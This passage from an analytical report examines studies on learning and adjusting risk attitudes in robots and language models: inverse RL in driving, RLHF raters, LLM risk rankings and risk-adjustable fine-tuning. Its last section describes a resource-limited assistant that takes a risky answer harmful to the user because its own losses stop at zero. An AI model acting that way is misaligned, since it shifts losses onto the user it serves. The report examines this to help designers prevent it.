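*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) tried this with ten people in a driving simulator. Participants used a steering wheel and pedals to follow another car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car chose a manoeuvre at random. It had a 30% chance each of carrying on, accelerating or slowing down, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. After a minute of practice, each person drove for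 one minute to train the model and another to test it. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues, including Singh, had introduced the game earlier that year with a cruder simulation.

Singh and colleagues compared their model with an otherwise identical one that assumed risk neutrality. Allowing for caution reduced the error in predicting the distance between the cars for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22%, with an average of 10.6%. The gains were largest for the most cautious drivers. One of them stayed about six car lengths behind, while a driver whom the model classed as risk-neutral stayed about three behind. Their model did worse than the risk-neutral one at a few moments when the cautious driver was far from the car ahead, but when the cars were close, it correctly predicted that the driver would brake, with a probability of 89%.

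The risk-neutral model represented another driver's caution as a difference in her goals. Both models gave weights to several aims, including not getting too close and not falling behind. The model that represented caution separately gave a weight of 0.64 to not falling behind and 0.07 to not getting too close, while the risk-neutral model gave them 0.23 and 0.19. The risk-neutral model could fit her early braking only by giving much less weight to keeping up, although the experimenters had asked her to keep up.

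The improvement in prediction is credible, because Singh and colleagues tested both models on a minute of driving that they had not used to fit either one. It is less clear whether the model measured caution, because nobody told the participants how likely each manoeuvre was. The driver who stayed six lengths back drove as if the car ahead had a 50% to 85% chance of slowing down, when the true chance was 30%. She may have known roughly how often it slowed and given those cases extra weight, or she may have thought it slowed more often than it did. A system that drives for her should respect her caution in the first case, but in the second it should tell her the real odds. Her driving would be the same in both cases, but telling participants the odds and seeing who moves closer would help to separate them.

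### Robots that expect people to play safe

For some tasks the reason for a person's caution hardly matters, because the machine only has to avoid getting in the person's way. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) had people stack cups alongside a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stayed up, but it fell 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points.

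Many robots use a "noisily rational" model of people, in which better options are more likely but mistakes happen. For these two towers it gives

P(unstable tower) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ × (21 − 20)))

where θ is zero or more and measures how reliably people choose the better option. Whatever θ is, the answer is never below one half. The model can't predict that most people will build the stable tower, yet a large majority of 50 people in an online survey said they would. Kwon and colleagues replaced it with cumulative prospect theory, the psychologists' model in which people bend both the payoffs and the probabilities and may count losses more heavily than gains.

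In the laboratory, ten people built towers with the robot and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot often reached for the cup that the person wanted when it used the noisily rational model. With a model that predicted human caution, it finished the tower sooner and moved its arm a shorter distance. People felt that they worked more efficiently with the second model, though their preference for it fell just short of statistical significance.

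Kwon and colleagues also asked 30 people whether they would stop at a yellow light or risk a $500 ticket. Most said they would stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although driving on was then better on average. The model with prospect theory fitted these answers much better, but it had no advantage when the light was 95% likely to turn red and stopping was the better choice. People also chose the better option 93% of the time when the two options differed widely in average value. So accounting for caution helps predict behaviour mainly when the averages are close.

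These gains are weaker evidence for personal risk alignment than they seem. In the online tower study, Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to everyone's choices together and scored it on those same choices. That method usually favors models with more adjustable parameters, and the models learned the caution of a group rather than of each person. In the laboratory, a robot that always expected people to choose the stable tower would probably have done about as well. The study also treats caution as a bias. A robot that only avoids someone's hand doesn't have to settle whether caution is a bias, but one that builds the tower for her has to decide whether to give up the extra point.

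Later methods can imitate people more closely without measuring their attitude to risk. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) infer a range of possible rewards for each action instead of a single figure, and compare the whole spread of results instead of only the average. Their method can distinguish two reward distributions with the same average but different worst cases, which older methods treat alike. They report that it performs better than earlier methods on simulated robots. But in their main experiments they set the degree of caution themselves, usually as CVaR at 5%, so the method can produce a cautious robot without measuring how cautious the person it copies was.

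### Which evidence about a person deserves trust

In the third part of their report, Clatterbuck and colleagues start from the data instead of the algorithm and consider three ways to fit an AI system to its user.

| Way of learning | What the system needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Records of what the user did | The records may leave out the options she rejected and why |
| Instruction | A description in words, such as "be risk averse" | She has to know her attitude, and models tend to apply instructions too widely |
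| Preference modelling | Her ratings of options, or choices between them | People find it hard to compare options that are nearly as good as each other |

One could instead start from a theory such as Buchak's and estimate each person's risk function. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against this, because experiments haven't shown that any one theory describes everybody. Different theories fit different people, and one person may need more than one. Somebody who buys both insurance and lottery tickets, for instance, seems cautious in one purchase and risk-seeking in the other. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect machine learning to do better without a fixed theory. This would avoid fitting the miser to the wrong formula, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the £58, because a flexible system that has seen only gambles with one prize still has to guess what he would do when the worse result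 is £36.

Each source of data can be judged by its reliability (whether it gives the same result when repeated) and its validity (whether it measures the person's attitude to risk and not something else).

| Source | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Price list: a series of choices between a safer and a riskier option | Low: results vary with the stakes, the odds and probably the order of the list | Low if the choices are imaginary |
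| Lottery pairs: one choice at a time between two gambles | Low for the same reasons, though each question is easier | Low if the choices are imaginary |
| Self-report about particular events | Low: people forget, and remember bad experiences best | Doubtful: people like to give a good impression |
| Self-report about risk in general | Fairly high | Fairly high, but coarse |
| Observed behaviour | No errors of memory, but chance patterns can mislead | High for choices of the same kind |

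The case against price lists and lottery pairs rests largely on a review that Holt and Laury published in 2014. They found little correlation between people's results in different tasks. For example, people look much more cautious when they sell a lottery ticket than when they buy one. The methods also rank people differently by how cautious they are, so a developer can't correct the results by subtracting the same amount from everyone's. Imaginary stakes add a further error, since Holt and Laury had shown earlier that people underestimate how cautious they will be with real money.

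Asking people directly works surprisingly well by comparison. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, from 0 to 10. The answers gave a fairly reliable picture of people's general tendencies. Reports of smoking, traffic offences and choice of occupation also predicted people's attitudes, and their behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. Dohmen and colleagues also asked separately about areas such as driving, health and money. Answers for the different areas correlated at about 0.5, and a single underlying trait could explain about 60% of the variation between people.

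Even a correlation of 0.5 between people's attitudes to risk in two areas means that one accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. A travel assistant that learns that Kate leaves early for the airport has therefore learned only a little about how to invest her savings. Her behaviour can also mislead the assistant about her attitude to risk when travelling, since she may reach the airport three hours early because that is when the bus arrives.

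Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference that an assistant could follow: those that people state, those that their behaviour reveals, and the deeper ones that would best serve their values. If Kate wanted an assistant because she always ends up at B, an assistant that only imitated her behaviour would never learn this, however accurate it became, but she could tell it in one sentence.

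### A few classes or a fitted model

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting by asking users directly about their attitude to risk and sorting them into five classes. Their example is a travel assistant that decides when its user should reach the airport for an international flight.

| Willingness to take risks | Class | Hours before the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extremely risk-averse | 6 |
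| 2–3 | More risk-averse than average | 4 |
| 4–6 | Average | 3 |
| 7–8 | More risk-loving than average | 2 |
| 9–10 | Extremely risk-loving | 1 |

The assistant would then adjust to the user within its own area, but wouldn't apply what it learned about flights to health or money. Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that classes may do better than learning alone because of overfitting. If the data are noisy, a model with many parameters will fit the noise and get details about the user wrong.

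Sorting people into classes by their attitude to risk can lose them little. Suppose a diner has r(p) = p^1.5, and the nearest class has Kate's p². The diner would try restaurant A if the chance of a table were above 59%, but the assistant, using the class's function, tries it only above 67%. They disagree when the chance is between those figures, which happens on about one evening in twelve if every chance of a table is equally common. The worst such mistake loses the diner about a fifth of the value of a dinner at B.

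However, classes don't remove the noise in people's answers. More than a third of the people in the Basel and Berlin study changed their answers by two points or more, which is enough to put someone in a different class unless the change is between 4 and 6. Even a single point can matter, since a traveller who answers 7 instead of 6 loses an hour at the airport. A smooth scale would have moved her by about half an hour. The general question is more reliable than the gambles, but the gambles are not very reliable.

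A class also records how cautious someone is, but not what form their caution takes. The miser and the person with square-root utility could both answer 3, and the assistant would then treat them alike when it offered the sure £58. The ten people in Lazzati and Metelli's laboratory whose choices depended on their winnings would need a class that changed during the game. Individual learning can handle these differences better, but only if the system sees sufficiently varied choices. Lazzati and Metelli's proof gives some support to both approaches, because it shows that a machine can in principle learn an individual's attitude to risk, but also that the records of a single app may never be enough.

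*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares three ways of changing a model's attitude to risk. Instructions in the prompt shifted it in the right direction but not by a controllable amount, showing the model examples gave unstable results, and further training worked for several models. If an assistant receives its user's attitude through a prompt, then, there is little point in measuring that attitude precisely, which is a practical reason to sort users into classes instead. A developer who can train a separate version of the model for each class could make the classes quite distinct.

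None of these studies tests classes against individual learning on the same people, so the prediction of Clatterbuck and colleagues remains a prediction. It is most plausible for a new user, and for choices that are rare or that differ each time. For frequent choices of one kind, a fixed class would waste good evidence. The two can also be combined. Suppose that the preferred arrival times of people in Kate's class have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and that one person's actual arrivals vary by an hour from trip to trip. After n trips, the best estimate gives her own average a weight of

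n / (n + 4)

and the class the rest. If her class calls for four hours and she has been arriving three hours early, the assistant should plan for three and a half hours after four trips, and for about three hours and twelve minutes after sixteen. Early on, a couple of unusual trips can't distort the plan much, and later the class hardly matters.

The formula treats each arrival as evidence of what Kate prefers, but it may not be. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the assistant could move a user to another class if her behaviour clearly conflicts with her answer. The assistant would do better to ask Kate first, because she may have given the wrong number or changed her mind, or there may be only one bus she can take.

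## Language models that have risk attitudes of their own

Measuring Kate's caution does little good if her assistant then acts on a different attitude to risk. An assistant built on a language model already tends to seek or avoid risk before Kate first uses it, because of the text it learned from and the training that made it helpful. Its developer may never have decided how much risk it should take.

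### What nobody asks the raters

Most developers train their models with some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They first train the model on good example answers. Then people compare finished answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to turn those comparisons into scores. In the last stage the developers train the language model to raise its average score. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

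average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π, π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before this stage. The KL term measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old one's, and β sets the size of the penalty for this drift.

Suppose the reward model scores a bad answer 0, an adequate one 1 and an excellent one 3. One version of the language model always writes an adequate answer, while another writes an excellent answer one time in three and a bad one otherwise. Both average 1, so apart from the penalty for drifting, training treats them as equally good. The payoffs are the same as in the rescue team's choice, so Kate would again want at least a 58% chance of an excellent answer before she gave up a guaranteed adequate one.

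Nobody asked the raters whether a one-in-three chance was enough. In the usual reward model, the gap between two scores reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other, by the same formula as the "noisily rational" model of people stacking cups, with θ set to 1. A gap of 1 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The scores therefore measure how much raters agree rather than how much they would risk. Almost everyone prefers an answer without spelling mistakes to the same answer with them, so the gap may be large, but hardly anyone would accept a real chance of a wrong answer to avoid a few misspellings. Using Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, researchers would instead ask raters what chance of an excellent answer, with a bad one as the alternative, is as good as a sure adequate one. If the raters said 60%, the adequate answer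 should score 1.8 on this scale.

Good and bad answers largely even out over hundreds of questions, but that does not make up for the harm from the one answer in ten thousand that tells somebody to take two medicines that are dangerous together.

RLHF also does not necessarily make a model's advice risk-neutral. The average in the formula is taken over the answers the model might write, not over the outcomes of following them. When an answer recommends a gamble, such as Kate's short layover, raters usually judge it before anyone has taken the flight, and a cautious rater will mark it down. The model then picks up some of the raters' caution, which need not match the user's. If raters see only how things turned out, they may give full marks to an adviser who bet a client's retirement savings and won. The model's attitude to risk after training therefore depends on who the raters were and what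 they saw, and the developer may have chosen neither with risk in mind.

### Six models and a hundred people

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) investigated what risk attitudes have emerged in language models. They gave three tasks to six models from different companies and to 100 people. In the first, participants fly a drone across a grid in a wind they can't see, and can either correct for drift or press ahead. In the second, they watch a simulated patient's vital signs and assign an urgency level from 1 to 5. In the third, they study the price histories of three assets and divide money among the assets.

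Participants also rated the danger in each trial from 0 to 100. The ratings help to separate caution from an overestimate of the danger, which the study of ten drivers could not do, because they let one compare what two participants do when they report the same danger. Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), and used a regression to estimate the average category E(x) at each level of reported danger x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their measure is

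risk attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

which is just the average of E(x) over all levels of danger. A participant whose decisions fall in a straight line from 4 at no danger to 2 at the greatest danger scores 3. So does one whose decisions fall from 5 to 1. The second is more sensitive to danger, which Sun and colleagues measure separately by the slope of the regression.

Each model did 100 trials of each task under varying conditions. In a separate test that repeated identical conditions, Sun and colleagues measured how often a model made its most common decision when it reported similar danger. The table gives this share, averaged over the three tasks, and the models' ranks, where 1 is the most cautious.

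| Model | Drone | Triage | Investment | Share of decisions that were the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 4 | 88.0% |
| Qwen3 Max | 4 | 5 | 5 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 87.7% |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 80.3% |

Five of the models rank in the same order of caution in all three tasks, but Grok 4 is the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' ranking by sensitivity to danger is not stable across tasks.

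The headline statistic leaves out Grok 4, the only model that breaks the pattern, and it is bad practice to report perfect agreement on that basis. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for perfect agreement, is 1.00 for the other five models (p = 0.017). With all six, the ranks in the table give a W of about 0.62 and, by the same approximation, a p-value of about 0.10, which most researchers would not count as significant.

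Even with one model excluded, luck is a poor explanation for the pattern. If the rankings were random, the chance that five given models would come in the same order three times would be 1 in 14,400. If one could drop whichever of the six spoiled the agreement, the chance would still be at most about 1 in 2,400. The exclusion does undermine any claim about language models in general, because one model in six had no stable rank, and a sample of six is too small to show whether the true share is nearer one in twenty or one in two.

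The ranks may also reflect more than attitudes to risk. In the drone task, the model rates the danger after the flight, so a bold pilot that has just hit several walls may rate the course as dangerous. It will then look like a pilot that detected the danger in advance and flew on anyway. Two models might also use a rating of 60 for different levels of danger. In triage, the "cautious" choice is to have the patient seen sooner, which protects that patient but may make others wait.

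A model can also have no clear attitude to risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* fitted many utility functions to the choices that six small open models made between lotteries. The best function predicted 94% of the choices made by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those made by a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Guessing would get about half right, so calling the second model cautious or daring would mean very little.

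### Are models more alike than people?

Sun and colleagues also report that the six models' risk attitudes cover only a narrow part of the range they found among people, which ran from very cautious to very aggressive. They attribute this to training that averages over many raters' preferences. If they are right, a user who wants an unusual attitude may not find it in any product, and choosing between companies would be a poor substitute for choosing from a menu of risk attitudes.

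Sample size alone would produce some of this difference. The highest and lowest of six values drawn from a bell curve are on average about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and with a hundred values they are about 5 apart. Six people picked at random would also have covered only about half the range. People had at most 15 minutes for each task, so their individual scores probably contain more noise, which widens the spread further. The comparison needs many more models, or a measure of spread that doesn't grow with the number of participants.

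The explanation is also uncertain, since Sun and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after preference training, and they accept that behaviour alone can't show why models differ. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* offers a hint from a questionnaire that financial planners use, which has a maximum score of 47. Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.8 before instruction training and 25.6 after it, while Qwen2.5-7B went from 26.9 to 22.7. Both became slightly more cautious, but they had started near the middle of the scale.

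### How well models guess other people's caution

A developer who knows nothing about a new user could ask a language model to guess how cautious the user is likely to be. Song, Liu and colleagues tested such guesses in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025). They took people's choices between lotteries from surveys in four cities. Then they had two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini, simulate each respondent's choices given only the person's age, sex, education, income and city. For both the real and the simulated choices, they estimated a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral person and rises with caution.

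| City | Respondents | People | GPT-4o's guess | o1-mini's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

One gamble from the Sydney survey shows the size of these errors. The survey offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5, which pays 10.25 on average, against sure payments of 8, 6 and 4. At the coefficient for real people, the gamble is worth the same as a sure payment of about 7.3, so a typical respondent would take the 8 but otherwise gamble. At o1-mini's coefficient it is worth 5.6, so a person with that coefficient would also take the 6. At GPT-4o's it is worth only 1.7, so a person with that coefficient would take every sure payment.

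Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and o1-mini both overestimate how risk-averse people are. They did so in seven of the eight comparisons, but o1-mini underestimated risk aversion in Hong Kong, by far the largest sample. On average, o1-mini's estimates were closer, but only GPT-4o ranked the four cities correctly. The cities' ranking may partly reflect differences between the surveys, since Dhaka and Nanjing used different lotteries from the other two, and the Dhaka respondents were all taxi drivers.

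Writing the prompts in Chinese for Hong Kong and Nanjing moved all four guesses further from the truth. GPT-4o's figure for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95, when the real figure was 0.13. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had learned mostly from English text. The simulated people were also too uniform, with a similar single-peaked distribution in every city, while the real distributions varied and sometimes nearly had two peaks.

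These errors are large enough that a developer should check a model's predictions against real people before using them to set a default, although both models are old and newer ones may predict better. An assistant that relied on GPT-4o's predictions about people in Sydney would turn down gambles that most of its users wanted, and the predictions alone would not reveal the mistake.

### Training a model on gambles

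If a model's attitude to risk doesn't suit its user, the easiest remedy is to prompt it to take a different one. On the financial planners' questionnaire, a cautious prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 22.7 to 15.9, and an aggressive one raised it to 44.6. There is no obvious prompt for matching a user whose own score is 30. Prompts changed the scores of models without instruction training much less, and Llama-3.1-8B reached only 31.2 with the aggressive prompt.

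*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* describes a test of whether examples help a model choose as a target utility function would. The model was no more accurate after seeing 40 of the function's choices than after seeing none.

For the further training, the researchers generated pairs of lotteries, used a target utility function to choose between them, and trained the models on those choices in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the chosen option. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make the chosen option more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then matched the target choices on new lotteries. The last column is the best possible score, which is below 100% because the target choices are partly random.

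| Target attitude | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly risk-averse | 83.5% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| Moderately risk-averse | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Strongly risk-averse, with constant absolute risk aversion | 68.0% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Risk-seeking | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Prospect theory, with losses counting more than gains | 85.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |

The method trains a model on comparisons between gambles, whereas ordinary preference training compares finished answers. It could in principle use a person's own choices, if she were willing to make enough of them. But all the targets were functions of money that the researchers combined with the true probabilities. None had a risk function like the miser's, so the results don't show whether a model could learn his kind of caution.

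The training also carried over unevenly. With four lotteries to choose from instead of two, the DPO models still agreed with their targets 71% to 94% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On a second questionnaire, attitudes to financial risk changed more than attitudes to health, ethical, recreational and social risks. An assistant trained on lotteries and then used for medical advice may therefore keep most of its old attitude to health risks. This is compatible with the stable ranking that Sun and colleagues found, since a model can be consistently bolder than others even if training one of its attitudes does not change the rest as much.

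### One level of caution, or a dial

Another approach changes the objective of preference training. In risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, developers train the model to raise its average score over the worst share α of its answers to each prompt, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Suppose a model could write an excellent answer (scored 3, as before) 60% of the time and a bad one (scored 0) otherwise. Its average score would be 1.8, higher than that of a sure adequate answer. But the worst half of its answers would contain four bad ones for every excellent one and average 0.6, which is lower than the adequate answer's score. Training therefore favours the adequate answer when α is below 60% and the gamble when α is above 60%.

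A developer who uses this method has to choose α before training, so every user gets the same level of caution. To let users change α afterwards, Liu and colleagues trained a single model on many prompts paired with different values of α. The model contains five small sets of adjustments to its parameters, and a small network uses the chosen α to determine how to mix them. For their main test model, this added about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

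They trained it at α = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested it at the levels in between. The table shows two of their three tasks, avoiding harmful answers and continuing film reviews as positively as possible. The scores are averages over the worst 20% or 80% of answers, and higher is better.

| Model | Harm, worst 20% | Harm, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
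| No further training, α stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Fixed at α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model did about as well as models that Liu and colleagues had trained separately for each level, and far better than a model that was only given the value of α in its prompt. Another language model, used to judge the answers for safety, also rated the adjustable model close to the separately trained ones.

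However, the table weakens the case for an adjustable model. On harmful answers, the model fixed at α = 10% came within 1% of the adjustable one at all four levels tested, and on the third task, avoiding toxic text, the two scored almost the same. Caution reduced performance very little on these tasks, so a developer could have fixed the level of caution for everyone. Only the film reviews showed a real trade-off, and those scores varied so much between training runs that the advantage of 0.90 over 0.79 is uncertain. The main tests also used a model with only 70 million parameters, and automatic scorers instead of people.

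Even if the dial works as well in larger models, it does less than a user might think. It makes very bad answers rarer, but it doesn't make the advice itself more cautious. An investment assistant set to α = 10% might recommend a volatile portfolio every time if the reward model gives such advice a high score. To represent the client's own attitude to risk, the scores would have to reflect what might happen to her savings. The dial also stops at α = 100%, which is risk neutrality, so it has no setting for somebody who likes risk.

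Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose α, but recommend that developers limit users to a tested range in medicine, law and emergencies. For harmful text, a fixed level seems right, because much of the harm falls on people other than the user and a low α has so little downside. Letting users adjust α makes more sense for tasks such as creative writing, where a bad draft affects only the user, who may gladly read nine bad drafts to get one brilliant one.

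### Agents that can run out

An agent may also change its attitude to risk partway through a task, without further training. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when a resource runs out, such as money or a user's patience. In the paper's example, an assistant keeps a running total of a user's satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if the total falls to zero. The assistant has 10 points left and one more answer to give.

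| Next step | Possible results | True average | Average as the agent counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90%: gain 10; 10%: lose 20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 95%: gain 10; 5%: lose 100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The last column differs because the agent can't lose more than the 10 points it has. Losing 20 and losing 100 both end the conversation, so they are equally bad for the agent. It therefore picks the extremely detailed answer here, although the user, who bears the whole loss, would be better off with the moderate one. With these numbers and one answer left, the agent picks the extremely detailed answer whenever it has fewer than 50 points. The same problem arises in limited companies, whose owners may gamble with a nearly bankrupt firm because the creditors will bear any further losses.

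When many answers are still to come, the agent does the opposite. If its total is low, it asks harmless questions until it has built up a reserve, because ending the conversation would forfeit everything it could still earn. Once the reserve is large enough, it maximises the average. Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculate that an agent with a low total gives up the risky answer when the number of remaining rounds exceeds a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200. A rough estimate agrees with this. Building up the reserve safely takes about nine extra rounds, which would otherwise earn around 7 points each, or 63 in all. A 5% chance of losing the rest of the conversation gives the same expected loss when about 180 rounds remain.

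The user in this example wants the best average outcome, and the designer told the agent to pursue it, so neither the user nor the agent has an unusual attitude to risk. Their interests still differ because the agent's losses stop at zero and the user's don't. They can also differ because the agent plans over a shorter period than the user cares about. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead will gamble when the balance is low, even though a user concerned with the next two years would want it to be careful.

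Heavier penalties don't help. If the penalty for the worst result were 1,000 points instead of 100, the true average of the extremely detailed answer would fall to −40.5, but the agent would still count it as 9. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding safe results instead. In the example, the designer would have to raise the reward for the neutral result from 1 to more than 9. That rules out the worst result, but the agent then asks for more detail, which is worth only 1 to the user, when it could have given the moderate answer.

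A simpler remedy may be available to a designer who controls the accounts: count the whole loss against the agent, even when the loss ends the task. The agent would then compare 7 with 4.5 and give the moderate answer. This works only if somebody measures the losses that come after the agent has stopped, which are easy to miss. For example, a trading agent's record ends when its account is empty, but its owner may still owe money.

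The theorems describe ideal planners that know all the odds and have a single resource. Jarne Ornia and colleagues think reasoning models already show signs of the same behaviour, but only testing can reveal how strongly a real assistant would react to a low balance. The tests would have to include low balances. A developer who always starts the agent with plenty of points will see only the moderate answer, and will not find out what the agent does with 10 points and one answer left.
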